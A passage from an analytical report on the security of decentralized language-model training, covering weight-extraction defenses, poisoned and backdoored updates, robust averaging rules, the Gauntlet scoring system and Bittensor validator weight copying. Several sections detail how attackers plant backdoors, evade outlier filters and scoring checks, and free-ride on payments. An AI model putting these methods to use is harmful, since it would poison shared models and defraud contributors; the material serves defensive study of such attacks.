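All the experiments simulated the participants on a single machine and used small models. The first set tested whether the transformations damage a finished model. After 10,000 transformations, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B changed by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. Long and colleagues fixed this by applying the transformations to a more precise copy on disk and reloading the working copy from it.

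The second set trained three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million weights, on 1.9 billion tokens. The best transformations were random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. Even moderate stretching made training much worse.

| Model | Final loss without changes | With orthogonal matrices | With moderate stretching (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
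| GPT-2 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.74 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.16 | 3.17 | 4.48 |

The defense added little overhead in these simulations. When running Llama 3.2 1B, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. A change every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory. Real networks could add delays that a single machine does not have.

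The training result also depends on the optimizer. Long and colleagues used Muon, whose updates remain equivalent when an orthogonal matrix rotates the weights. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, which lacks this property because it scales each weight's update separately. Avraham and colleagues present the defense as an extension of their approach, and the training procedure they describe for Pluralis-8B does not include it.

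Long and colleagues considered two ways to recover a usable model from mismatched pieces. The first is to solve for the missing product B. If the same text passes through the model at times t and t′, the activations X at the boundary satisfy X(t′) = X(t)B, and an attacker who recorded both sets of activations may be able to calculate B. This would take almost no compute compared with training. Long and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily get identical inputs at both times and that organizers could easily prevent this.

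The second method is to train the mismatched pieces until they work together. When researchers applied a different transformation to each layer of Llama 3.2 1B and joined the layers, the model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. Training it further to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch.

The attacker therefore saves at most 40% of the cost of training, which helps little if training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the figure comes from one training method on a small model and a modest target. It does not rule out an attack that needs less compute, and Long and colleagues' measure of protection assumes that the attack tested is the best one available. If B can be found with little compute, an attacker could avoid the 60% cost.

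### What the operators held

Pluralis hosted machines in every stage of Pluralis-8B. After the run opened to outsiders, the machines were divided roughly as follows, with computing power measured between updates 20,000 and 30,000.

| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis machines | Contributor machines | Computing power (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4,030 |
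| Each of five middle stages | 4 | 4 | about 12 | 5,345–5,711 |
| Last stage | 6 | 16 | 0 | 8,061 |
| Whole run | 32 | 44 | about 60 | 39,749 |

A copy of the public dashboard that Avraham and colleagues describe, from 19 May 2026, shows Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power. The run began to admit outsiders at about that time, so the figure isn't an average for the whole run. The loss was then 2.92, compared with 2.41 at the end. Pluralis later supplied about 56% of the computing power, if its machines in the middle stages were as fast as those in the first.

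Pluralis's share of the computing power matters less than the roles its machines had in the run. One machine in each stage is enough to hold the whole model, and Pluralis had at least four in each. It saved checkpoints of the stages every 500 updates, and only its machines averaged the copies' weights. Because it also ran the trainers, it could see the training texts, the loss, and the activations and gradients at every boundary between stages.

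A contributor saw the weights of one middle stage and the activations and gradients that passed through it. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this was true only of the contributors. They acknowledge elsewhere that the run was not fully decentralized and depended on Pluralis's machines. Even if Pluralis had used Unextractable Protocol Models, it would still have held a matching set of stages at all times.

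Some accounts overstate how many outsiders took part. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes the 8-billion-weight run as using "thousands" of GPUs. Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributor machines with one GPU each, run by 176 operators, and admitted about 60 machines at a time. With Pluralis's 44 machines, roughly 100 GPUs were working at once. The "thousands" figure may come from Node0-7.5B, for which Snewin reports more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. That run's only defense against dishonest contributors was checking that they were running the right software, a check Snewin calls weak.

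Macrocosmos held every stage of Orion-100B, since that run had no outside contributors.

According to Pluralis, workers in the September 2026 run, Pluralis-13B, passed activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers. With this design, no central trainer can observe the whole pipeline, but an operator with a machine in every stage would still have the full model.

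## Poisoned updates, and what federated learning research says about them

Contributors to a data-parallel run also change the weights they receive. Averaging includes a made-up update like any other, so a hostile contributor can poison the model by submitting one.

### What one contributor can do to an average

A plain average does not limit how far one contributor can pull the result. If one update is a thousand times as large as the others, the average points in almost exactly the direction its sender chose. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues note in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) that a single malicious worker can stop ordinary parallel training from converging this way. A broken machine can do the same by accident, so researchers study faults and sabotage together and call both Byzantine failures.

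Size checks catch oversized updates, but a patient attacker can send updates of normal size that push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Honest contributors correct part of the error whenever it makes the model's predictions worse, but the attacker keeps adding to it. The organizers may mistake this for ordinary poor training.

The attacker may also want to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works well on most inputs, but gives an output that the attacker chose when an input contains a trigger, such as a rare word. The trigger rarely appears in honest contributors' texts or in ordinary benchmarks, so honest training does little to remove the backdoor and the benchmarks miss it.

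### Federated learning

Researchers first studied these attacks in federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. Google uses it for next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. In each round, a central server picks some devices at random and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server averages these differences and applies the average to the model. DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient is the same difference with the sign reversed, so attacks on federated averages can in principle work on data-parallel runs too.

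Federated learning aims to protect private data, such as the messages people type, while decentralized training aims to pool computing power and usually works with public text. An update can leak information about the data used to compute it, so newer federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result of many updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that secure aggregation also helps attackers, because the server cannot tell whether the total includes a malicious update, let alone who sent it.

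### A backdoor planted in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoors on two models. The first was an image classifier with 2.7 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The server picked 10 of the 100 participants each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. The second model had 10 million weights and predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The server picked 100 of about 83,000 participants each round, and the attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word.

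An attacker who only trained on doctored data achieved little, because honest updates diluted its contribution and the backdoor soon disappeared from the model. A more effective attacker trained a model that did well on both the normal task and the backdoor, then enlarged its update a hundredfold to cancel the dilution. After one such update from one participant, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the normal task did not suffer.

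The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training, though one of the weaker word backdoors still worked more than 20 rounds later. Backdoors that resembled honest data, such as the green cars, faded faster than unusual ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish. It considers attacks over many rounds more realistic in practical systems than replacing the model all at once.

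With repeated attacks, an attacker controlling 0.01% of participants, or about eight, could make the word backdoor work half the time on average. Each round drew 100 participants at random, so one of the eight was selected in only about one round in a hundred. Poisoning the training data alone took far more participants. The number was 400 according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results.

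Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained attacking models to stay close to what a server would consider normal, and the models evaded fairly sophisticated detectors. Evasion is easier in federated learning because phones hold very different data, so even honest updates vary widely.

### Averages that resist outliers

Organizers can replace the plain average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. The most common rules use the median, the trimmed mean or clipping.

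To compute the median, the server sorts the values that contributors sent for each weight and takes the middle one. If fewer than half of the contributors are hostile, this value lies within the range of the honest ones. However, sorting takes more computation than adding, and the server needs to see the individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The median also discards information. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports 84.2% accuracy for the median on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed, compared with 86.6% for the plain average. Covenant-72B compresses updates so that contributors send only 64 of every 4,096 numbers. With 17 contributors, the median for a weight would therefore be zero unless at least nine of them sent a value for it. If their choices overlap little, training would hardly change the model.

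The trimmed mean removes the k largest and k smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. In the same comparison it matched the plain average at 86.6%. Like the median, it requires sorting and access to individual updates. The organizers must also guess in advance how many contributors are hostile. If they guess two out of 20, the rule discards a fifth of all values even when there is no attack, which wastes some of the contributed computing power. When updates are heavily compressed, the values that contributors do send are also likely to be among the extremes that the rule removes.

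Clipping limits each update's norm, its overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If an update's norm ‖s‖ exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖s‖, which shrinks it without changing its direction. This takes very little computation and also reached 86.6%. A low limit slows honest training, a high one lets more harm through, and neither stops an update of normal size that points in a harmful direction. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes how attackers can adapt the enlarged-update backdoor to get past size limits and statistical checks.

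### Small shifts that pass the filters

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that outlier-resistant rules can make matters worse. Honest updates differ somewhat because contributors train on different examples. Attackers who shift their values in the same direction but stay within this natural spread look like ordinary contributors. They can estimate the spread from their own machines, without seeing anyone else's data.

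In the main test, 51 workers with similar data trained a classifier of about 1 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a fifth of them shifted every value in their updates by one standard deviation. In a separate test, 12 of the 51 planted a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the corner of an image. The table compares the results with the accuracies Shejwalkar and colleagues report for the same rules on dissimilar data. Krum, one of the rules tested, picks the single update closest to its neighbors. Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates and then applies a trimmed mean.

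| Averaging rule | Accuracy on dissimilar data (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Accuracy lost to small shifts (Baruch and colleagues) | Backdoor success (Baruch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 66% | 95.1% |
| Median | 84.2% | – | – |
| Clipping | 86.6% | – | – |

The losses in the third column must be relative, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Baruch and colleagues tested a variant of the trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median.

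The plain average held up best in this test because it diluted the attack. If 24% of workers shift their values by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. The other rules look for agreement near the middle, where the attackers' identical values are, and throw out honest values that would have balanced them. But one oversized update still defeats the plain average, and with stronger settings on a simpler task, the backdoor worked against it every time.

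### Why production systems looked safer

Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that such experiments assume unrealistic attackers. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. The researchers instead assumed that attackers control the data on 0.1% of devices, or the updates from 0.01%, and ran the strongest attacks they could design against plain averaging of updates.

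| Task | Accuracy without attack | Doctored data on 0.1% of devices | Doctored updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. The last column gives that conclusion less support, since one hostile device in 10,000 reduced the model's accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three tasks. The evidence for robustness is stronger for systems with simple defenses. Even with 1% of devices hostile, outlier-resistant rules kept the accuracy loss below 1% in most settings, and clipping protected the model as well as rules that need more computation.

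The study covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose these attacks because a modest loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time and affects every user. Baruch and colleagues found them less interesting because the attacker gains nothing afterward and the server is likely to notice and react. In a run that publishes its model for others to build on, backdoors matter at least as much, and the study's reassuring results don't apply to them.

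Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied federated learning among at most a hundred organizations, such as banks or hospitals. Doctored data had no effect there, even with plain averaging. They thought doctored updates were unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A whitelisted run such as INTELLECT-1 fits this description fairly well. A permissionless run has just as few participants but no such contracts.

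### One contributor out of twenty

Each of Covenant-72B's averages combined at most 20 updates, so a single selected contributor supplied at least 5% of the result and typically about 6%. That is at least 50 times the 0.1% share in the reassuring studies and 500 times the 0.01% share. A contributor with good scores could also take part in round after round, whereas the eight attackers in the word-prediction test were rarely selected.

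Baruch and colleagues needed a 20% share of participants, which would be 200 million phones in Gboard but only four places in a round of Covenant-72B. By Cruz's estimate, renting four suitable servers would cost about $200 an hour in total, though the attacker would still have to get all four past the validator's selection.

Covenant AI's main protection in the averaging itself is to scale updates relative to the median size in the round. If the round has R selected updates sᵣ and M is the median of their norms, the average becomes

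m = (1/R) × Σ (M / ‖sᵣ‖) × sᵣ

so that every update enters with the same size. Suppose that 19 honest contributors send updates of size 1, all pointing the same way, and an attacker sends one of size 1,000 in the opposite direction. Without scaling, the average is

(19 − 1,000) / 20 = −49.05

and the model moves 49 times its normal distance in the wrong direction, which would probably ruin it. With scaling, the median size is 1, so the attacker's update shrinks to size 1 and the average is

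(19 − 1) / 20 = 0.90

The model makes 10% less progress than usual in that round. The result in this example would be the same if the software shrank large updates and left small ones unchanged.

The attacker can still choose the direction of its update, and moves the model in that direction by 0.05 of a full-sized update per round. Over 200 rounds, or about three days, these shifts add up to ten full-sized updates unless honest contributors' updates counteract them. Honest updates will do so if the shifts make ordinary text harder to predict, but are unlikely to if the shifts affect only the model's response to a rare trigger.

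Assuming that honest updates all point the same way also makes the defense look stronger than it is. If the 19 honest updates were perpendicular to one another, their combined contribution would have size √19/20, or about 0.22, and the attacker's 0.05 would be nearly a quarter as large. Real updates should fall somewhere between these extremes. The median is safe as long as honest contributors hold more than half the places. An attacker with 10 of the 20 places could raise it by submitting oversized updates.

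Templar-1B, the earlier run, scaled 15 updates to the same size each round and then averaged them. It applied only the sign of each averaged number, so an attacker could not make any weight move farther than usual. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty or hostile contributors and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated. They acknowledge that bad behavior that the scoring system misses remains a risk. They rejected more elaborate defenses because many add considerable work or slow training.

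Compression does little to restrain a patient attacker. Each update can change only a small part of the model, but an attacker who picks different positions each round can reach every weight in 64 rounds, which takes less than a day.

### Similar data and visible updates

One advantage of open training runs over federated learning is that the organizers assign the training data and can make it similar for everyone. In Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues assume that each contributor trains on a random sample of the same data, so they expect honest updates to have similar sizes and unusual ones to stand out. Federated learning on phones lacks this baseline. However, the attack in *A Little Is Enough* also relies on contributors having similar data.

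The second advantage is that organizers can see each update, so they can test it before accepting it and trace a bad one to the account that sent it. If they discovered the attack later, they could also go back to an earlier model, though they would lose the honest work done since. They could do none of this with secure aggregation.

In Covenant-72B, attackers could also see the updates. A contributor who waits until shortly before the deadline can fit its own update to the others without having to estimate them. Lidin and colleagues already had to design the scoring system to discourage copying during this window.

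Gauntlet's loss test should stop crude sabotage, but a backdoor with a hidden trigger need not change the model's loss on the text sampled for the test. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores show that nobody wrecked the model, but they cannot show whether it contains a backdoor.

### Recomputing a random sample of updates

Gorbunov and colleagues combined clipping with spot checks for training without a central server. In their method, all contributors have access to the same data, and a public random number decides which examples each one uses, so any contributor can repeat another's calculation.

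1. Each contributor publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its gradient before sending the gradient itself. It cannot change its answer later without others noticing.
2. The contributors average the gradients with centered clipping, which limits how far each one can be from a common reference point. This keeps the damage from any single step small.
3. After the step, they jointly draw another random number that no one can predict or influence. It picks some of them to recompute the gradients of others instead of their own.
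4. If a checker reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the cheat if the report is right, or the checker if it is false.

The additional messages do not grow with the size of the model. The method needs a majority of honest contributors, and it cannot work with private data. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee a chosen accuracy against such attackers if contributors have different data. They report that the system was effective when they trained ALBERT-large, a small language model, with almost half of the contributors malicious.

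If a run like Covenant-72B checked one of its 20 contributors per round, and the checkers were honest, a persistent attacker would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of going undetected for 20 rounds and less than a 5% chance for 60 rounds, or about 21 hours. The checks would use about 5% of the computing power. But each check would mean repeating 20 minutes of work on eight GPUs, and if a checker accused someone, every other contributor would have to repeat the work too. The attacker's earlier updates would also remain in the model until someone removed them.

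### Attacks on language models

Recent studies have tested language models large enough to be useful, mostly in fine-tuning, where contributors adapt an already trained model to a task. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 contributors fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B without a central server. Each contributor trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights of about 80 MB, and exchanged it with three neighbors in each of 24 rounds.

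One contributor, the attacker, added a trigger word to 15% or 30% of its training examples, depending on the dataset, and replaced their answers with refusals. By the end, its neighbors refused 48–63% of requests containing the trigger, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. The worst-affected contributor refused 78%, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker. The contributors also passed the backdoor on to others. In one of the setups, the refusal rate stayed normal for about ten rounds before rising steeply, so an early test would have missed the backdoor.

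Unlike the attackers in the 2018 study, this one did not have to enlarge its update, possibly because its share was so large. Each contributor averaged its own adapter with three others, so the attacker supplied a quarter of every neighbor's average in every round. One contributor in Covenant-72B had a share of about 5%, and the result does not show that this would be enough.

Research on training data suggests that a contributor with a small share of a run might be able to poison the model. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which poisoning 0.01–0.1% of a model's pre-training data left harmful behavior that survived later fine-tuning. A contributor that handles 5% of a run's text could reach 0.1% by poisoning a fiftieth of its share. This is only an extrapolation, since compression and averaging may weaken the effect, and the contributor would also have to get its updates past a validator,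 which someone poisoning a data set does not.

Biswas and colleagues also developed a defense, CHORUS, in which contributors test the adapters they receive by prompting them. The first test shows the adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it, because adapters with a refusal backdoor do so far more often. All recipients then vote. The second test collects refusal sentences the adapter tends to produce and checks whether it has memorized one. Including a memorized sentence in the prompt hardly makes the adapter more likely to write it, since the probability was already high.

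In the setup where the researchers ran the tests separately, each missed 8–10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. Across all setups, CHORUS reduced the backdoor's success among the attacker's neighbors to at most 2.2% and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, while an existing detector rejected more than a third. CHORUS made fine-tuning take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

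CHORUS relies on most of each contributor's neighbors being honest, and it checks specifically for refusals. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, for example, would need a different test. Splitting the model into stages does not remove the threat. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a working backdoor from a single middle stage while fine-tuning a model with 1 billion weights.

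## Scoring and paying contributors, and how they cheat

A permissionless run relies on strangers to lend expensive machines, so it usually pays them. Cruz estimates that a suitable server costs $50 an hour. At that rate, a contributor who took part in all of Covenant-72B's rounds, which lasted about 90 days, would have spent roughly $109,000. Few people would donate that much to a model they don't own.

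Payment also attracts free-riders, who want the reward without the expense. If an invented update earned as much as a real one, they could collect the full reward without renting a server, while honest contributors would still have to cover their costs and might leave. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) warns that open training is vulnerable to free-riding and adverse selection, in which the offer mostly attracts people who contribute little, unless its incentives account for timing, data quality and gaming.

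Templar-1B and Covenant-72B paid their contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own token, TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate markets with their own tasks and rules. Covenant-72B ran on subnet 3. Miners, who are the contributors in these runs, do the work, and validators score it. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the network gave 41% of each subnet's new tokens to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

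### How Gauntlet scores an update

Gauntlet, the scoring system in both runs, tests what an update does to the model, not how the contributor computed it. The validator measures the model's loss L on a random sample of training text D. It then applies one contributor's update Δ to its own copy of the weights θ and measures the loss again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the LossScore is 0.003. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The factor β shrinks the update before the test. Lidin and colleagues set it below the learning rate because a single update is noisier than the average of many, and a large step can make a good update look harmful.

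LossScores vary widely from round to round, even when a contributor changes nothing. Comparisons within a round are more reliable, so the validator treats each round as a match between the contributors it tested. It feeds their ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to update each contributor's LossRating.

Templar-1B ran for 20,000 rounds, and its validators could compare only five contributors per round. If 25 contributors had taken part, a validator would have tested each one every five rounds on average, but in any five rounds it would have missed about a third of them.

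A good LossRating does not prove that the contributor did its own training, so the validator runs another test. Each round it assigns every contributor its own portion of the training text. An update should help more on text that the contributor trained on than on other text, so the validator compares the two LossScores and keeps a running average, μ, of the results:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

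The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. If a contributor passes nine tests out of ten, its μ settles around 0.8. A contributor that ignores its assigned text passes about half the tests by chance, so its μ stays near zero.

The validator also runs cheap checks on a larger group, which always includes the current top contributors. It checks that each update arrived during a short window at the end of the round and has the right format. It also compares the contributor's copy of the model with its own, using the few weights that each contributor sends every round. With N such weights and a learning rate of α,

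SyncScore = (1 / αN) × Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(contributor)|

The limit is 3, which corresponds to about three updates because each update in Templar-1B moved a weight by exactly α. When a contributor fails any of these checks, the validator multiplies its μ by 0.75. Four failures in a row leave 32% of the original value, and eight leave 10%. The SyncScore shows only that a contributor has the current model, so a free-rider can pass without training by downloading and applying everyone else's updates.

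The final score combines both measures:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

A contributor's share of the payment is then

share = (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)² / Σ (PeerScore − lowest PeerScore)²

where the sum covers all contributors. In Templar-1B, the 15 contributors with the highest shares each supplied one-fifteenth of the average that updated the model. The others had no influence on the model but could still earn tokens.

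Covenant-72B used the same system with a few changes. The validator could assign overlapping text to different contributors, and it gave a negative score to any update that helped more on random text than on assigned text. It selected an average of 16.9 of 24.4 submissions per round, leaving about three of the 20 places empty. This suggests that many submissions failed a check or were too poor to use, although Lidin and colleagues do not report how many came from cheaters.

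### What squaring the score does

Gauntlet (Lidin et al.) squares the scores to encourage people to combine their hardware, so that someone with ten GPUs produces one good update instead of registering ten weak contributors.

Suppose one contributor scores 10 and ten others score 1 each, after subtracting the lowest score in the run. Without squaring, the strong contributor would earn 10/20, or half the payment. With squaring, it earns 100/110, or 91%, and the others get less than 1% each.

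This works as intended only if ten times the hardware produces a score about ten times as high. The table shows what a contributor with ten GPUs earns at different scores when competing with ten contributors who each have one GPU and score 1.

| Score of the ten-GPU contributor | Share without squaring | Share with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 29% |
| 3.16 | 24% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |

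If the owner of the ten GPUs registered ten separate contributors scoring 1 each, they would earn half the payment. Combining the GPUs earns more only if the single update scores more than √10, or about 3.16, times as high as one GPU's. The published results do not show whether it would. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor that trained on 800,000 tokens per round clearly outperformed one that trained on 400,000, but they tested only that one doubling. There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain. Within a round, ten times as much text reduces the random noise in a gradient only by a factor of about 3.16. OpenSkill also uses only the ranking, so winning by a wide margin raises the rating no more than winning narrowly.

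The lowest score also affects pay. Suppose two honest contributors score 24 and 20 in a run where the lowest score is 19. They are 5 and 1 above the minimum, so the better one earns 25 times as much. If a free-rider joins with a score of 0, they are 24 and 20 above the minimum, and the better one earns only 1.44 times as much. A single useless account can therefore remove most of the reward for combining hardware. In Covenant-72B, contributors have less incentive to split their hardware, because each needs at least eight B200 GPUs to take part.

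### Copying, double registration and doing less

Because the updates are public, a free-rider can download someone else's and submit it before the deadline. The copied update lowers the loss, so it may earn a high LossRating. But the original contributor trained on different text, so the copier's μ and PeerScore should stay near zero.

The test checks whether an update helps more on the contributor's assigned text than on other text, so it does not measure how much of the update the contributor computed. A copier could train briefly on its assigned text and add the result to a copied update. The copied part should help about equally on both samples, so the small part the copier computed would determine which sample the update helps more. Random differences between the samples might hide such a small effect, so this cheat would not always work. The published results do not include a test of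 it.

Contributors could prevent direct copying by publishing a hash of each update before uploading the update, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' method. The published version of Gauntlet instead relies on the short upload window and the assigned-text test.

In double registration, one person creates several accounts and submits the same update under each. Lidin and colleagues expect the assigned-text test to stop this as well, because each account has different text, so an update trained only on the first account's text should give the others a μ near zero. But the cheat could train one update on the text of two accounts and submit it under both, collecting two payments for one contributor's work. The update would help more on either account's text than on random text. This advantage would be smaller than if the cheat had trained on one account's text alone, but the test records only whether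 it is positive. A validator could also reject identical updates, but the cheat could make small changes to each.

Training on less data than expected is harder to define as cheating, because Gauntlet doesn't count tokens. The standard software for Templar-1B aimed for about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but contributors could change the software. A contributor that processed less than the others should rank lower and earn less. If everyone halved their work, however, the rankings and payments would stay the same while the model learned more slowly. This would need almost all contributors to cooperate, since anyone who kept working normally would earn more.

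The results of Templar-1B suggest that competition pushed contributors in the intended direction. For the first half of the run, its loss fell faster per round than that of a centralized reference run with 15 workers processing 400,000 tokens each. Lidin and colleagues infer that contributors processed more data or tuned their settings. They could only estimate the total number of tokens processed, at 100–200 billion, compared with 120 billion in the reference run. The final models scored about the same: 51.0% each on the HellaSwag benchmark, 71.4% and 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% and 58.9% on ARC-Easy.

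### Tuning to the score, and hiding a trigger

Contributors earn more when their updates lower the loss immediately, so they adjust their training settings to achieve that. This can help everyone, but the update that does best on the next test doesn't always lead to the best model thousands of rounds later. Lidin and colleagues also warn that contributors trying to raise their scores may send faulty updates without meaning any harm.

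The payment formula also doesn't account for when a contribution arrives. Contributors' shares add up to 100% every round, whether the model is improving quickly or has stopped improving. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* argues that an early contribution during a critical phase can be worth far more than the same computation after the loss has leveled off.

A high score can also hide a backdoor. Suppose that a fraction q of the training text contains the attacker's trigger. If an update lowers the loss on ordinary text by g and raises it on triggered text by h, its expected LossScore is

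(1 − q) × g − q × h

Say that an honest update would lower the loss by 0.0030. The attacker uses part of its update for the backdoor, so it lowers the loss on ordinary text by only 0.0029. If the trigger appears in one text in a million and the backdoor raises the loss on those texts by 10, a very large amount, the score is about

0.0029 − 0.00001 = 0.00289

The backdoor makes the model worse on texts that contain the trigger, but this lowers the score by about a third of one percent, even if the validator tests the update on the whole training set. A sample of 1,000 texts would usually not contain the trigger. The attacker can make up for the small loss on ordinary text by training on more data than its rivals.

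This update would also pass the other checks, because the attacker trains on its assigned text, keeps its copy of the model current and uploads on time. Rescaling limits the size of the update but not what the model learns from it.

The numbers are invented, and the other contributors' updates might weaken the backdoor, so the calculation shows only that the score gives little protection against it. In decentralized reinforcement learning, a related setting, *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports that one attacker's crafted answers poisoned over 60% of honest models' output within 20 iterations.

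### Validators who copy each other

Gauntlet depends on a validator running its tests honestly, but the tests also cost money. Bittensor lets several validators score the same miners and combines their scores using Yuma Consensus, which gives more influence to validators with more stake.

For each miner j, the method finds the highest score w that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. It then reduces any score above that limit to w. Suppose that validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only a quarter of the stake supports 0.9, but 60% supports at least 0.3, so the 0.9 counts as 0.3. The miner's total is

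0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

and its share of the miners' payment is this total divided by the sum of all miners' totals. A validator with little stake therefore can't enrich an accomplice just by giving it an extreme score.

Validators earn more when their scores agree with the consensus. This discourages favoritism, but it also rewards copying. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, large copiers used to wait until the others' scores became public, calculate the stake-weighted median for each miner and submit that. They matched the consensus better than any single honest validator could, earned more per staked token and avoided the cost of testing. According to *Weight Copying* by Taostats, a site that publishes Bittensor data, new validators are tempted to copy because high returns attract other people's stake, and some miners ignore validators with little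 stake. If most validators copy, the scores depend on the few who still test miners, and miners who do poor work keep earning longer.

Bittensor counters score copying with commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, which stay hidden for a set number of 72-minute periods before the system reveals and uses them. Copiers can therefore see only old scores. If miners' performance has changed since then, the copied scores will disagree with the consensus and the copiers will earn less.

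*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by Opentensor, the foundation behind Bittensor, tested the idea on about two days of historical data from 30 subnets. It added an imaginary copier with 5% of the stake to each subnet and compared the copier's earnings per token with the median validator's.

Hiding scores for up to about a day pushed the copier below the median on 20 subnets. On the other 10, copying still paid at least as well as honest work. On most subnets, hiding scores for more than six hours made little further difference.

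The copier's earnings did not fall far enough in any subnet to make quitting worthwhile. Validators keep 18% of what they earn for people who stake tokens with them, so a copier would do better to give up validating and stake its tokens with an honest validator only if it earned 82% or less of the median. This comparison leaves out the money the copier saves by not testing, so copying could remain profitable even at somewhat lower earnings.

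According to Bittensor's guide, commit-reveal fails if miners' rankings hardly change, because old scores are then almost as good as new ones. This is a particular problem for Gauntlet, which uses OpenSkill to keep ratings stable from round to round. Hiding scores for longer helps but delays recognizing new contributors, so the working paper advises giving newcomers more time before the network can remove them.

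Newer versions of the defense may work better. TrustedStake, which manages people's staked tokens, says in TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* that the gap in returns between copiers and other validators is now "negligible". The company credits both Bittensor's changes and its own service, so it is not a neutral source.

The working paper also suggests testing the validators by occasionally giving them work whose correct score the network already knows. If the network does this with probability p and sets the penalty for a wrong answer in proportion to 1/p, cheating should be unprofitable even when tests are rare. For Gauntlet, this could mean submitting a deliberately harmful update and seeing which validators approve it. The paper leaves the idea for future work.

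### Does the money follow good work?

Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, tested how well Bittensor's payments match performance. They collected about 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In each subnet, they calculated the correlations between stake, reward and a "trust" score that Bittensor assigns. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.

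| Quantities compared | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.50–0.80 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Stake and trust | About 0 | 0.45–0.65 |
| Trust and reward | 0.10–0.30 | About 0.50 |

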